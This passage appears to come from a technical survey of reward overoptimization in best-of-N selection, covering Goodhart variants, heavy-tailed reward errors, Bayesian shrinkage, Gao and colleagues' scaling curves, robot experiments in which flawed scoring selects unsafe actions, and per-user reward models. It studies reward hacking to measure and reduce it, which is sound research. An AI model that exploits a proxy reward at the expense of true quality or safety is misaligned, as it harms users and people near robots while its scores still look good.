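She prefers shorter answers up to s = 2, where her reward peaks at 1, and finds answers beyond that too short. The estimated reward is a weighted sum of traits and therefore linear in s, so the program always picks the shortest candidate.

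For the selected candidate, s averages m(N), and s² averages m(N)² plus the variance of the maximum. For N = 10, m(N) is 1.539 and the variance is 0.344, so the true reward averages 1.539 − 0.25 × (1.539² + 0.344), or 0.86.

| Candidates N | Estimated reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | −0.25 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.86 |
| 30 | 2.04 | 0.94 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 0.89 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 0.58 |
| 10,000 | 3.85 | 0.12 |

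The true reward of the selected answer peaks at around 30 candidates, and most of the gain comes from the first ten. After the peak, the estimated reward keeps rising while the true reward falls. With 100,000 candidates, the selected answer would be worse on average than one picked at random.

Ordinary tests would not reveal the problem. Across random candidates, the linear estimate has a correlation of 0.94 with the true reward. It also ranks 99.8% of random pairs correctly, because the shorter answer is worse only if the two answers' brevities add up to more than 4. The formula ρ·m(N) fails here because it assumes the true reward is also linear.

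For the same reason, more choices between ordinary answers help little. A strictly linear model cannot fit a curve, however many choices it is given. If the developer adds a squared term, the program must estimate the curve from the user's choices, but only about 1 pair in 400 would show the user preferring the longer answer because the other was too short. Ten choices will almost never include such a pair. Pairs that include a very short answer would be far more informative.

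*Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) constructs a similar case for choosing the level of a treatment. The true outcome rises to a peak and then falls as the level increases, and the data contain no noise. The fitted model recommends the most extreme treatment and predicts an outcome comparable to the best achievable one, but the real outcome is zero. Fitting the model on one part of the data and evaluating it on another doesn't remove the error, because both parts come from the same ordinary range of treatments.

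A little search can still help when the estimated reward has the wrong shape. *Steered Not Stirred* (2026) proves that steering by an imperfect reward increases the true reward if the steering is weak enough and the imperfect reward predicts the true one better than a constant would. The linear estimate of brevity easily meets the second condition. The theorem doesn't specify how weak the steering must be, and a service that has only the estimated reward can't find the peak in the table.

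### Rare but very large errors

The true reward can also fall when the scoring network occasionally makes a huge mistake. Suppose the true reward is standard normal and the estimate is exact for most candidates, but one candidate in 200 contains unusual formatting that adds 10 to its score and is unrelated to its quality. With 10 candidates, a faulty score is unlikely and the selected answer has an average true reward of 1.46. With 100 candidates the average is 1.57, but with 500 it is only 0.84, because at least one of them usually has the formatting and wins whatever its quality. With 10,000 the average is back up to about 2.2, because about 50 candidates have the formatting and the program picks the best of those.

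The recovery occurs because the faulty scores are all too high by the same amount. If errors could be of any size, the program would keep finding larger ones instead. The long-run result depends on how quickly large errors become rare. A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if the probability of exceeding x eventually falls more slowly than any exponential function of x. Otherwise it is *light-tailed*, like the normal distribution.

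In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) model the estimated reward as the true reward plus an error independent of it, and consider only answers whose estimated reward exceeds a threshold. They prove that if the error is sufficiently light-tailed and the true reward has no upper limit, the average true reward of these answers grows without limit as the threshold rises. If the error is heavy-tailed and the true reward has a much lighter tail, the average returns to that of a random answer, because extremely high scores then come far more often from large errors than from very good answers. They call this outcome catastrophic Goodhart. They also show that limiting the KL divergence doesn't rule it out, since very slightly raising the probability of a few answers with extreme errors can enormously increase the average estimated reward.

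In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) study a true reward spread evenly between 0 and 1. When the estimation error follows an exponential distribution, stricter selection raises the average true reward at first and then has no further effect, a pattern they call weak Goodhart. When the error follows a power law (a heavy-tailed distribution), the average true reward rises at first, then drops sharply to what it would be without any selection, which they call strong Goodhart. But if the true reward has a heavier tail than the error, the highest scores remain a good guide to it.

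Kwa and colleagues tested for heavy tails in two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. The larger model's scores for 16,000 texts generated by a language model were approximately normal, as were the smaller model's scores for 30,000 random strings of tokens. The larger model's scores for random strings were harder to classify. They also used an optimization method to look for strings with extreme scores, but the gains it found were small, and the strings were so improbable that a language model would practically never produce them. They measured scores rather than errors, but light-tailed scores suggest light-tailed errors. A weighted sum of a few light-tailed base functions is also light-tailed, so the program doesn't make a user's reward heavy-tailed by adding such functions together.

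Light tails guarantee a good outcome only if the errors are independent of quality, and Kwa and colleagues doubt that they are. In one of their examples, the true reward is standard normal. Answers within one standard deviation of the average have a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 2, and the scores of all other answers are exact. The error averages zero at every level of quality and has a light tail. Yet a score of 8 is much more likely to come from a mediocre answer with an error of 7 or more than from an answer whose true reward is 8, so sufficiently strict selection picks mediocre answers. Kwa and colleagues think dependence between error and quality is the most likely explanation for the falling curves that Gao and colleagues found.

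### Kinds of Goodhart effect

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways optimization can break the link between a measure and a goal.

*Regressional* Goodhart comes from noise. A high score is due partly to quality and partly to error that happened to raise it. The optimizer's curse and the effect of noisy user weights are both examples. Manheim and Garrabrant consider regressional Goodhart unavoidable whenever the measure is inexact.

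*Extremal* Goodhart occurs when selection reaches unusual cases in which the relationship between measure and goal no longer holds. The brevity example is an instance. Manheim and Garrabrant call its cause model insufficiency and describe a very similar case, in which a simple curve fits the observed range well because the terms it leaves out are small there. They distinguish this from a change in regime, where the relationship itself changes in the extreme region, so even a model that is exactly right for ordinary cases fails there. Gao and colleagues expect extremal Goodhart to be the main cause of the falls in their experiments.

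*Causal* Goodhart occurs when someone changes the measure without changing the goal. If informative answers tend to be long, a reward may favour length, but padding an answer doesn't make it informative. Garrabrant argues in his original post, *Goodhart Taxonomy*, that this problem disappears if one only selects among existing cases instead of altering them. By that definition, best-of-N avoids causal Goodhart, but a program that rewrites an answer to raise its score may not. Gao and colleagues apply the term to selection as well, and expect it to look much like regressional Goodhart in their data.

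*Adversarial* Goodhart requires another agent that exploits the measure for its own goals. For example, a website owner could write text that an assistant is likely to quote and that scores well with many users. Ordinary sampling from a reference model involves no such agent.

The difference between regressional and extremal Goodhart matters most for choosing N. According to *Goodhart Taxonomy*, when only regressional Goodhart is present, the option with the highest score is still the best bet, even though its score is too high. For extremal Goodhart, the post recommends an option with a high score, but not one so high that it lies far outside the range in which the measure was learned. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on the theory of rational agents, calls regressional Goodhart the easiest kind to beat ("just use Bayes!") and extremal Goodhart harder to anticipate.

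### Shrinking the estimate toward the average user

Smith and Winkler propose a Bayesian adjustment to correct for the optimizer's curse. The program starts with a *prior*, the distribution of weights among users. It combines the prior with a user's choices to get a *posterior*, the distribution of weights that remain plausible for her, and scores answers with the posterior's average. This pulls each estimate toward the population average, more strongly when her choices provide little information.

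Suppose users' weights on brevity are normally distributed with a mean of 0.3 and a standard deviation of 0.5. A new user picks the shorter answer in 80% of her pairs, which on its own suggests a weight of 1.39. As in the earlier example, the shorter answer in each pair scores 1 higher on brevity, so the squared standard error is about 6.25/k. The posterior mean is approximately

0.3 + (1.39 − 0.3) × 0.25/(0.25 + 6.25/k),

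where 0.25 is the variance among users. After 5 choices this gives 0.48, after 20 it gives 0.78, and after 80 it gives 1.13.

Unlike shrinking all the weights toward zero by the same factor, shrinking them toward the population average can change which candidate wins, because it supplies weights for traits that the user's choices give no information about. In the earlier example, the regularizer was itself a prior in which the average user cares about neither trait. It set the weight on formality to zero, so the program picked candidate A (brevity 2, formality 1.5) over candidate B (brevity 1, formality 0), although the user dislikes formal answers. If the average user's weight on formality is −1 and the program uses that instead, with a brevity weight of 1.18, A scores 0.86 and B scores 1.18. The program now picks B, the answer she would prefer.

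If the prior and the model are correct, scoring candidates by their posterior mean removes the overstatement. Each candidate's score then equals its expected true reward, given the user's choices and the candidates. This also holds for the top-scoring candidate, because the scores alone determine which one it is. Searching a thousand candidates instead of ten therefore introduces no bias. Under the same assumptions, picking the candidate with the highest posterior mean gives the highest expected true reward that any selection rule can achieve with the same information.

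### When extra caution is justified

Suppose candidate A's reward has a posterior mean of 2.0 and a standard deviation of 1.5, while B's has a mean of 1.8 and a standard deviation of 0.2. A simple uncertainty penalty that subtracts one standard deviation from each mean gives A a score of 0.5 and B a score of 1.6, so the program picks B. If the posterior is correct, B gives the user 0.2 less reward on average than A would. The posterior mean already accounts for the uncertainty in the estimate, so a further penalty needs a separate reason.

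The posterior mean is guaranteed to be the best choice only if the prior and the model are correct. A personalization program will rarely meet this condition, because its prior comes from other users, who may differ from the current one, and its base functions are incomplete.

But an uncertainty penalty helps only if it reflects how the model is wrong. In the brevity example, suppose the fitted weight on brevity is λ̂, with standard deviation τ, and the program penalizes uncertainty by subtracting cτ from the weight. A short answer's score is then (λ̂ − cτ)s, which is still linear in s, so the shortest answer still wins as long as λ̂ is larger than cτ. As the user makes more choices, τ shrinks and the penalty disappears, but the error in the shape of the reward remains.

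The penalty works better if the program allows for a curved reward. Let the estimated reward be s − as², where a is uncertain, with mean zero and standard deviation 0.2. The mean estimate is still a straight line, but subtracting one standard deviation gives s − 0.2s², which peaks at s = 2.5, close to the user's real optimum of 2. The penalty helps here because the prior wrongly made a preference for ever shorter answers at least as plausible as one that levels off. If a developer had learned from other users that a is usually about 0.25, they could use that as the prior mean, and maximizing the posterior mean would then find the optimum without any penalty.

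Caution also makes sense if bad answers harm the user more than good answers help her. If a typical answer has a reward of zero, A has about a 9% chance of being worse than typical and B has almost none. A user who would stop trusting the service after one poor answer may be better off with B, even though A is better on average. Subtracting a multiple of the variance is a standard way to express this caution, and any multiple above about 0.09 makes B the better choice. The right multiple depends on how much a bad answer would harm the user, which can't be inferred from her choices between pairs of ordinary answers.

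## Best-of-N scaling with reward models trained on many people's choices

In 2022, Gao and colleagues made the first systematic measurements of overoptimization in language models, using reward models trained on many people's choices. Earlier papers had mentioned isolated cases.

### A gold reward model in place of people

Gao and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, called the gold model, as a stand-in for people. A language model wrote pairs of answers to a wide range of instructions, and in each pair the answer with the higher gold score counted as the chosen one. The researchers trained smaller reward models, called proxies, on up to 90,000 of these comparisons. The proxies had 3 million to 3 billion parameters. The researchers then ran best-of-N with a proxy's score as the estimated reward and the gold score as the true reward.

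One of their prompts was a riddle about what is full of holes but still holds water. With 10 candidates, a small proxy selected "A sponge", which had a gold score of 0.48. With 100, it selected a sentence about tornadoes, which had a much higher proxy score but a gold score of −0.34. With 30,000, it selected an answer about potholes with a gold score of 0.55. Results for a single prompt are erratic, and the gold model also makes mistakes. Averages over many prompts are much smoother, but they measure how well a proxy tracks the gold model rather than people.

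### The best-of-N curve

Let d be the square root of the KL divergence, calculated with the formula ln N − (N−1)/N. Gao and colleagues found that the average gold reward, measured from its value at N = 1, follows

gold reward = d(α − βd),

where α sets how fast the reward rises at first and β how strongly further search reduces it. They chose this formula using data for up to 1,000 candidates, then tested its predictions successfully with up to 60,000.

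The slope of the curve is α − 2βd, so the gold reward peaks at d = α/(2β), where it equals α²/(4β). (A caption in the paper mistakenly gives α/(2β) as the maximum score.) The gain reaches three quarters of its maximum at half the peak distance and falls back to zero at twice the peak distance.

The earlier example of a user who likes brevity up to a point has almost the same curve. The true rewards in that table, measured as improvements over a single random candidate, are all within 0.03 of d(1.5 − 0.48d), which peaks at d = 1.56, or about 30 candidates. Four candidates give about three quarters of the maximum gain, and the gain falls back to zero at roughly 50,000.

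Larger proxies had a smaller β, which Gao and colleagues interpret as greater robustness to search. Increasing the reference model from 1.2 billion to 6 billion parameters didn't have the same effect. Search improved the larger model's answers less, but the gold reward peaked at nearly the same KL divergence.

### How many comparisons a proxy needs

With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size learned almost nothing. Gao and colleagues measured learning by the loss on new comparisons, where guessing gives a loss of ln 2, or about 0.693. Averaged across proxy sizes, the loss was 0.686 after 2,000 comparisons and 0.655 after 8,000. Best-of-1,000 sampling also gained little gold reward when the proxy was trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons.

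Training four times on the same 2,000 comparisons reduced the loss only to 0.684 and left the gold reward unchanged, so the proxies needed new comparisons, not just more training. Above the threshold, more comparisons raised the gold reward and reduced overoptimization, and larger proxies generally improved faster. α and β followed a clear formula in proxy size but not in the number of comparisons. Larger proxies needed about as many comparisons as smaller ones to start learning, although Gao and colleagues caution that this contradicted some of their other internal findings.

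A user who makes ten choices supplies 1/200 of the threshold amount. A proxy trained on those choices alone would be useless, but with shared base functions, the choices only have to set a handful of weights rather than millions of parameters.

Bakshi and Bose (2026), in *Goodhart in the Planner*, make this difference precise for rewards that are weighted sums of known features. They prove a bound on how many comparisons are enough to guarantee a gain from search. The bound grows roughly in proportion to the number of features. It also grows as the candidates vary more widely than the compared pairs did, so the guarantee can require many comparisons even when there are few features.

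### More comparisons, and noisier ones

Aouad and colleagues repeated Gao and colleagues' experiment with newer and larger models. Their gold model has 70 billion parameters, and their proxies are Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 4 billion. They varied the number of comparisons, M, from 600 to 300,000 and searched up to 8,192 candidates. For each proxy, they recorded the highest average gold reward it reached at any N.

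This peak grew in line with √(ln M). For the smallest proxies, the formula explained 99.2% of the variation in the peaks, compared with 80.3% for a formula based on √M. According to the fit, a tenfold increase from 600 to 6,000 comparisons adds about 14% more reward than another tenfold increase to 60,000. Each further improvement of the same size therefore takes more than ten times as much data. A formula based on ln M fitted the smallest proxies almost as well, so the exact formula is less certain than the slow growth.

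The same smooth curve fits proxies trained on as few as 600 comparisons, with no sign of a threshold at 2,000. This is probably because the proxies started from much better language models. But Aouad and colleagues used 300 comparisons for each prompt, so the smallest dataset covered only two prompts, and the larger ones had more prompts as well as more comparisons.

Their theory also suggests letting the KL divergence grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, M. The KL divergence of best-of-N is close to ln N − 1, so a developer would raise N roughly in proportion to M.

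The gold model in the original experiment was always consistent, whereas people often disagree. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) say annotators typically agree 60% to 75% of the time. They reproduced the original results with openly available models and up to 12,500 candidates, and also ran a version with 25% of the labels reversed. When they selected answers by the average score of five proxies, the gold reward fell at large N only with the noisy labels. In Aouad and colleagues' noisy version, 33.6% of the labels differed from the gold model's ranking. The peak still grew at about the same slow rate, though the fit was looser.

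Two papers from 2025 tested the effect of noise in reinforcement learning, which trains the language model to score well instead of selecting among its answers. In *Two Minds Better Than One* (2025), reversing 30% of the labels made the gold score decline late in training, and the resulting model's win rate was 48.7%, compared with 74.3% for clean labels. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) reports that 15% noise lowered the gold reward for every training method tested. The same paper also used human judges, and their ratings suggest that the fall in quality is not just a result of using a gold model. They rated the model's answers higher after 79 steps of standard training than before, but by 158 steps the ratings had dropped sharply, even though the estimated reward had kept rising.

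### Reward models that don't show a fall

*Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) found that when best-of-N uses existing reward models, the true reward often does not fall as N grows, at least while N is small. It tested 13 reward models with up to 32 candidates on five kinds of task with checkable answers, including mathematics, science questions and programming. The true reward was whether the answer was correct.

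The top-scoring eighth of answers were correct less often than average in only 6 of the 65 combinations of model and task, and all six involved programming. With one reward model, the share of correct programs peaked at N = 2 and was 5.9 percentage points lower by N = 32. With three others, including one with 340 billion parameters, generating a single program without selection worked best. These results are compatible with Gao and colleagues' curves, which extend to far larger values of N. Gui and colleagues point out that a set of 32 candidates can't rule out a fall beyond 32.

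If answers are ranked by estimated reward from 0 (worst) to 1 (best), and Q(u) is the average true reward of answers at position u, then the expected true reward of best-of-N is the average of Q(u) with weights N·u^(N−1). It can fall as N grows only if Q(u) decreases somewhere. A decrease confined to the top 1% of the ranking barely affects ordinary accuracy figures, but with 64 candidates, about half the selected answers come from that 1%.

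A downturn doesn't require heavy-tailed errors, as Kwa and colleagues' example showed. Gui and colleagues prove a more general result for normally distributed errors that vary more at some quality levels than at others. As N grows, the average true reward of the selected answer approaches the quality level where the errors vary most. If they vary most for poor answers, best-of-N eventually does worse than picking at random. In one of their simulations with errors of this kind, the true reward fell at large N even though the scores ranked 83% of pairs correctly.

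In the tests on real tasks, however, low ranking accuracy was about as good as a measure based on the top of the ranking at identifying cases where a smaller N would have been better. By contrast, on Personalized RewardBench, where the goal was to suit individual users, accuracy was only weakly related to the selected answers.

### Best-of-N in robot models

Robots can also use best-of-N by generating several possible actions and carrying out the one with the highest score. Bakshi and Bose tested this in simulation on opening a drawer and sliding a plate, using scores learned from comparisons. The candidates were slightly altered copies of an action from a program that already performed the task well.

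Choosing among 16 candidates using scores learned from 500 comparisons lowered the true return from 755 to 530 for the drawer and from 878 to 375 for the plate. With 2,000 comparisons, selection was better than taking a single candidate at every N tested.

The usual accuracy test did not reveal the problem. In related experiments, the robot averaged many candidate plans, giving more weight to those with higher scores. A score learned from 500 drawer comparisons agreed with 88% of new comparisons, but its correlation with the true return across the robot's own candidates was only 0.07.

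One author also judged 300 pairs by eye, marking 55 as too close to call. The score learned from those judgments was the most accurate on new comparisons, at 97%, but a strong search using it never opened the drawer in 20 runs. When the researchers instead ordered every pair by true return, including those 55, the drawer opened in 6 of 10 runs. A search often has to choose between similar candidates, so a score that is reliable only for obvious differences can fail.

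In a November 2026 paper on reward hacking in robots, Khattar, Liu and colleagues studied a model that turns camera images and written instructions into actions. They ran it on 60 simulated tasks, ten times each, with 1 to 75 candidate actions. A second simulation predicted the outcome of each candidate over five control steps. The score gave equal weight to progress on the task and safety, such as keeping clear of a person's hands.

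The researchers put errors only into the simulation that produced the scores. In one version, they added random noise of about 10 centimetres to the predicted positions of objects. In the other two, the simulated arm responded too weakly or too strongly to commands. The table shows how often the robot completed the task safely and how often it broke a safety rule.

| Scoring method | N | Safe completion | Runs with a violation |
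|---|---|---|---|
| No selection | 1 | 43.8% | 10.3% |
| Accurate simulation | 75 | 49.8% | 4.5% |
| Noise in object positions | 75 | 44.5% | 9.8% |
| Arm responds too weakly | 75 | 48.7% | 7.8% |
| Arm responds too strongly | 75 | 47.8% | 9.5% |

On average, imperfect selection was still slightly better than no selection. Noise in object positions removed nearly all the benefit. With the errors in the arm's response, most of the improvement in safe completion remained, but much less of the improvement in safety did.

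Some groups of tasks did worse as N grew. When the simulated arm responded too strongly, safe completion in the most difficult tasks involving people fell from 82% with 30 candidates to 70% with 75, and violations rose from 10% to 18%. Khattar and colleagues chose these examples after seeing the results, but this one persisted when they increased the runs per task from 10 to 18. The estimated reward of the selected actions also fell in this group, so the result doesn't fit the typical pattern, in which the estimated reward rises while the true reward falls.

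Unsafe actions were selected for two reasons. Sometimes the score correctly included a violation, but progress on the task outweighed it. Giving safety more weight can prevent this. In other cases, the simulation missed the violation. When the researchers considered only actions that the noisy simulation rated as safe, the number of selected actions that were in fact unsafe rose from 95 with 5 candidates to 161 with 75. No rule that relies on the same predictions can filter out these actions.

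### From a pooled reward to one user's reward

The reward fitted to one user has some of these problems too, because its base functions are also neural networks trained on many people's choices. If no base function detects a fault, changing the user's weights cannot exclude it. Such faults correspond to the violations that the robot's simulation missed.

The curve will differ between users. In the linear case from the previous section, the gain ρ·m(N) is close to 1.3ρd for up to 1,000 candidates, so α is about 1.3ρ, in standard deviations of the true reward. With six base functions, the estimated correlation ρ rises from 0.65 after 10 choices to 0.86 after 40, which raises α from about 0.85 to 1.1. If β stayed the same, the maximum gain would be 75% higher and would occur at a larger N. For a user whose fitted weights point the wrong way, α is negative. Experiments with a single gold model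 can't show this variation, because every proxy learns the same preferences.

Noise is also a different problem when the reward is estimated from one user's choices. In a dataset of 46,000 comparisons with 25% noise, the share of wrong labels will be close to 25%, and many of the errors cancel out. If users make ten choices each, and each choice has a 25% chance of being wrong, about 47% of users will make at least three wrong choices and about 6% will make none.

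Neither the threshold of 2,000 comparisons nor the rule of raising N in proportion to M gives a safe number of candidates for a user with ten choices, because both describe reward models that learn everything from one pool of comparisons. Gui and colleagues' mostly favourable results are about correctness, which is the same for every user, so they offer little evidence about how well the highest scores reflect one person's taste.

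## Best-of-N scaling with a reward model for each user

Zhang and He studied search when users want different things. They trained a separate reward model for each user and measured how the selected answers changed as N grew from 1 to 30. An ordinary per-user reward model often did little better than a pooled one, and sometimes did worse. A different training loss made the per-user model far more useful for search. However, these users had long histories, and most of the benefit disappeared when the researchers used only part of each history.

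### Scoring candidates against the user's own text

Zhang and He used five writing tasks: news headlines, titles of scholarly papers, abstracts, product reviews and Reddit posts. They took the 30 users with the longest histories for headlines and titles, and 20 such users for each of the other tasks. For every prompt, they gave a language model with 4 billion parameters three to five similar texts by the user and had it generate 30 candidates. Removing duplicates left an average of 25 headlines and 17 titles per prompt.

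As a stand-in for the true reward, they use ROUGE, which measures how much a text's wording overlaps with the user's own text. They average two versions. ROUGE-1 counts shared words, and ROUGE-L measures the longest series of words that appears in both texts in the same order, even if other words come in between. For example, one user wrote the headline "Prince Harry Scores A New Job, Says Goodbye To His Pilot Uniform". The candidate "Prince Harry Hangs Up His Wings" shares three words with it and would score about 0.33 under the usual formula.

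The researchers trained each user's reward model to predict the ROUGE scores of candidate answers to that user's past prompts, so no user chose between two answers. They used 80% of each user's data for training and the rest for testing.

The study compared three kinds of reward model, all built on the same language model with 1.5 billion parameters. The pooled model was trained on all users' data. The deterministic per-user model was trained on one user's data and predicted a single score for each candidate. The probabilistic per-user model predicted both a score and a variance, which expresses how far off the score is likely to be. Scoring 30 candidates with a model this small takes about 0.07 seconds, while generating one candidate takes 1.5 seconds.

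### How much of the possible gain each model achieved

The best possible selection picks the candidate with the highest ROUGE score, which requires knowing what the user wrote. Its results improved roughly in line with √(ln N), where N is the number of candidates. On titles and reviews, it outperformed a language model fine-tuned on the user's own writing with only 5 to 10 candidates.

On titles, the pooled model's selections were no better than random. On reviews, the deterministic per-user models did worse than the pooled model, even though they were trained on each user's own data. Only the probabilistic models improved steadily with N on all five tasks.

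On headlines, a random candidate had an average ROUGE score of about 0.129. Selecting from 30 candidates raised the average to 0.139 with the deterministic models, 0.179 with the probabilistic models, and 0.230 with perfect selection. The deterministic models achieved about a tenth of the possible gain, and the probabilistic models achieved about half.

Zhang and He repeated the comparison after prompting the language model with a written description of the user's style, and again with both the description and the similar past texts. The probabilistic models performed best in all ten combinations of task and prompt, achieving 51% to 84% of the possible gain at N = 30. The deterministic models beat the pooled model in all ten, so their earlier poor result on reviews depended on how the language model produced the candidates.

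Selecting with the pooled model sometimes made the results worse. When the prompt contained both the description and the past texts, picking the headline it scored highest out of 30 lowered the average ROUGE score from 0.376 to 0.316.

### Two ways a reward model fails a user

As in the earlier linear case, the gain from best-of-N depends on the correlation between the estimated and true rewards. Zhang and He calculated this correlation separately for each user and for each prompt, and used the results to define two failures.

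*User-level collapse* means that a reward model gives nearly the same score to everything a user might be shown. Zhang and He count a user as collapsed if the correlation between the model's scores and quality is below 0.1, and α is the share of collapsed users. A user can also fall below this threshold when the model's scores vary widely but are unrelated to quality.

*Query-level reward hacking* means that estimated and true rewards are negatively correlated among the candidates for one prompt. The share of prompts where this happens, measured among users who haven't collapsed, is β. The α and β used here are unrelated to those in Gao and colleagues' curve. This use of "reward hacking" is looser than usual, because a negative correlation can arise by chance. A score with no information about the true reward would be negatively correlated with it on about half of all prompts.

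The two shares enter a formula for the average true reward of the selected candidate:

true reward ≈ μ + (1 − α) · [(1 − β)ρ₊ − β|ρ₋|] · σ · c√(ln N).

Here μ is the average true reward of a random candidate and σ is the standard deviation among candidates. The average correlation is ρ₊ on the prompts where it is positive and ρ₋ on those where it is negative. Zhang and He set the constant c so that the formula matches the curve for perfect selection, where the correlation is 1. Everything between μ and σ forms the effective correlation. For headlines, the measurements were:

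| Reward model | α | β | ρ₊ | ρ₋ | Effective correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled | 0.33 | 0.45 | 0.222 | −0.214 | 0.017 |
| Deterministic per-user | 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.273 | −0.202 | 0.093 |
| Probabilistic per-user | 0.00 | 0.08 | 0.523 | −0.168 | 0.467 |

For the deterministic models, the bracket equals 0.67 × 0.273 − 0.33 × 0.202, or 0.116. One user in five has a collapsed model and gains nothing, so multiplying by 0.8 gives 0.093. The formula predicts 9% of the gain from perfect selection, close to the tenth these models achieved. For the probabilistic models it predicts 47%, and they achieved about half.

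The bracket is the average correlation over all prompts, since it adds the positive and negative parts back together. Knowing β helps diagnose a weak reward model, but it doesn't change the prediction. As in the linear case, the formula can't describe a true reward that rises and then falls.

Across the five tasks and three kinds of model, the predictions differed from the measured ROUGE scores by about 3% on average. The weaker models' scores hardly changed with N, which made them easy to predict. The deterministic models' score on headlines rose by only 8% between 1 and 30 candidates, so even a constant prediction would have had a small error. The largest error, 8.8%, was for the pooled model on headlines.

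Chance explains part of β. With 25 candidates, a score unrelated to quality would still have a correlation of about ±0.16 with it on a typical prompt. The pooled model's negative correlations on headlines averaged −0.214, so some probably reflect real errors, but many may be due to chance.

Negative correlations were also more common on prompts whose candidates were about equally good, where picking the wrong one did little harm. On Reddit posts, the pooled model's correlation was negative on 43% of the prompts whose candidates differed little in ROUGE score, but on only 8% of those whose candidates differed a lot. The formula doesn't account for this pattern because it uses the same σ for every prompt.

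Collapse was more frequent among users whose candidates had similar ROUGE scores. On headlines, the deterministic models collapsed for 5 of the 15 users with the least variation in these scores and for 1 of the 15 with the most. The figures were 3 of 10 and 1 of 10 on reviews, but there was no difference on Reddit posts. A developer can calculate this variation from the training data before running any search, though these groups are too small to give more than a rough idea of the risk.

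### Why predicting a variance helps

The deterministic models learn mainly by minimizing the squared error (y − μ)², where y is a candidate's ROUGE score and μ now stands for the predicted score. The probabilistic models minimize

½ ln σ² + (y − μ)²/(2σ²),

where σ² is the predicted variance. A large variance reduces the second term, so the model can lower its loss on a candidate it can't predict by declaring itself uncertain. The first term makes this costly, which stops it from doing so everywhere.

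The variance σ² determines how strongly each example influences the predicted score μ. The gradient of the loss moves μ toward the actual score y with strength (y − μ)/σ². If the model predicts 0.10 for a candidate with a ROUGE score of 0.30, the strength is 20 at a variance of 0.01 and 5 at a variance of 0.04. With that prediction, the loss for this candidate is lowest when the variance equals the squared error, 0.04. Examples that the model can't fit therefore have less influence, and the model is less likely to memorize accidental patterns in them. Zhang and He give this as the reason for the fall in β.

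They explain the fall in α the same way, but less convincingly. For a user whose candidates all have similar scores, a constant prediction is already nearly right. The squared error and the best variance are then both small, and small differences between candidates affect the prediction more. This could also prevent collapse, but through the opposite mechanism.

Averaged over the five tasks, replacing the deterministic models with probabilistic ones reduced α from 0.15 to 0 and β from 0.25 to 0.06. The effective correlation rose from 0.19 to 0.61, compared with 0.20 for the pooled model. The program selects candidates by predicted score alone, and taking the variance into account during selection brought no further improvement.

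The loss had a second component, a ranking term that penalizes the model when it fails to score a very good candidate clearly above a worse one. Zhang and He tested the two components separately on headlines with N = 30:

| Training loss | Correlation across all candidates | ROUGE of selected headline |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 0.790 | 0.139 |
| Squared error and ranking term | 0.790 | 0.139 |
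| Variance loss | 0.916 | 0.156 |
| Variance loss and ranking term | 0.916 | 0.179 |

The ranking term did not help the models trained on squared error. Adding it to the variance loss nearly doubled the gain from search without changing the overall correlation, presumably by improving the order of the best candidates.

The squared-error models' overall correlation of 0.790 is also far above their effective correlation of 0.093, probably because it is easier to write matching headlines for some articles than for others. A model that recognizes the easy articles will predict ROUGE scores well overall, but this doesn't help it choose between two headlines for the same article.

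Giving the deterministic models a quarter as many adjustable parameters didn't help. Their selections were 6% better than random instead of 8%, and α and β hardly changed. Overfitting from too many parameters is therefore unlikely to explain their failures. But in the main experiments, the two kinds of per-user model also differed in learning rate, batch size and number of passes through the data, so the loss may not account for the whole difference between them.

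### Shorter histories and larger searches

To find out how much data the probabilistic models need, Zhang and He trained them on part of each user's history and tested them on the same headlines as before. The table shows the average ROUGE score of the selected headline. A randomly chosen candidate scores about 0.128 on average.

| Share of history | N = 5 | N = 10 | N = 15 | N = 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
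| 10% | 0.134 | 0.133 | 0.133 | 0.130 |
| 25% | 0.134 | 0.137 | 0.137 | 0.136 |
| 50% | 0.138 | 0.143 | 0.145 | 0.141 |
| 100% | 0.158 | 0.166 | 0.172 | 0.179 |

With a tenth of the history, the score rose slightly over the first five candidates and did not improve over the next 25. With half of the history, it peaked at 15 candidates. The score was still rising at 30 candidates only with the full history.

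This looks like overoptimization that sets in earlier when the user has supplied less data, but the evidence is weak. The declines, from 0.134 to 0.130 and from 0.145 to 0.141, are within the variation between runs. When Zhang and He repeated their main experiment ten times, the standard deviations ranged from 0.002 to 0.007. Those repetitions drew new candidates but did not retrain the reward models, which would probably add more variation.

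The lack of improvement is a little more informative than the declines. If the correlation were the same at every level of quality, the gain over a random candidate would grow by about three quarters between N = 5 and N = 30. With the full history, the gain did grow by that much, from 0.029 to 0.050. With a tenth of the history, the same growth would have produced a score of about 0.138 at N = 30, but the actual score was 0.130. The models trained on little data may therefore be least reliable among the candidates they score highest. Zhang and He make a similar point about reward models in general, noting that very good candidates are rare in the training data and differ from one another in subtle ways.

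Using the full history instead of half of it roughly quadrupled the gain over a random candidate at N = 30. This is surprising because the correlation across all candidates rose only from 0.887 to 0.916. For the full history, Zhang and He's comparison includes only the N = 30 figure. The other three figures in that row come from a separate test of the same kind of model, so the full-history models may have differed from the rest in more than the amount of data.

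### How far the results apply to a new user

Even a tenth of these histories is much more data than ten choices. Zhang and He trained on 80% of up to 3,000 scored examples for each headline user, so a tenth could be as many as 240 examples. A ROUGE score also contains more information than a choice, because it shows how much better one candidate is than another. Zhang and He exclude users with almost no data from the scope of their method and suggest that asking those users questions would work better.

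Another limitation is the use of ROUGE both to train the reward models and to judge the results. For the headlines selected from 30 candidates, Zhang and He also used embeddings to measure how similar in meaning they were to what the user wrote. By this measure, the probabilistic models' selections were 6% better than random picks, but the deterministic models' were 2% worse and the pooled model's were 6% worse. Selecting with the deterministic models therefore increased the overlap in wording but slightly reduced the similarity in meaning.

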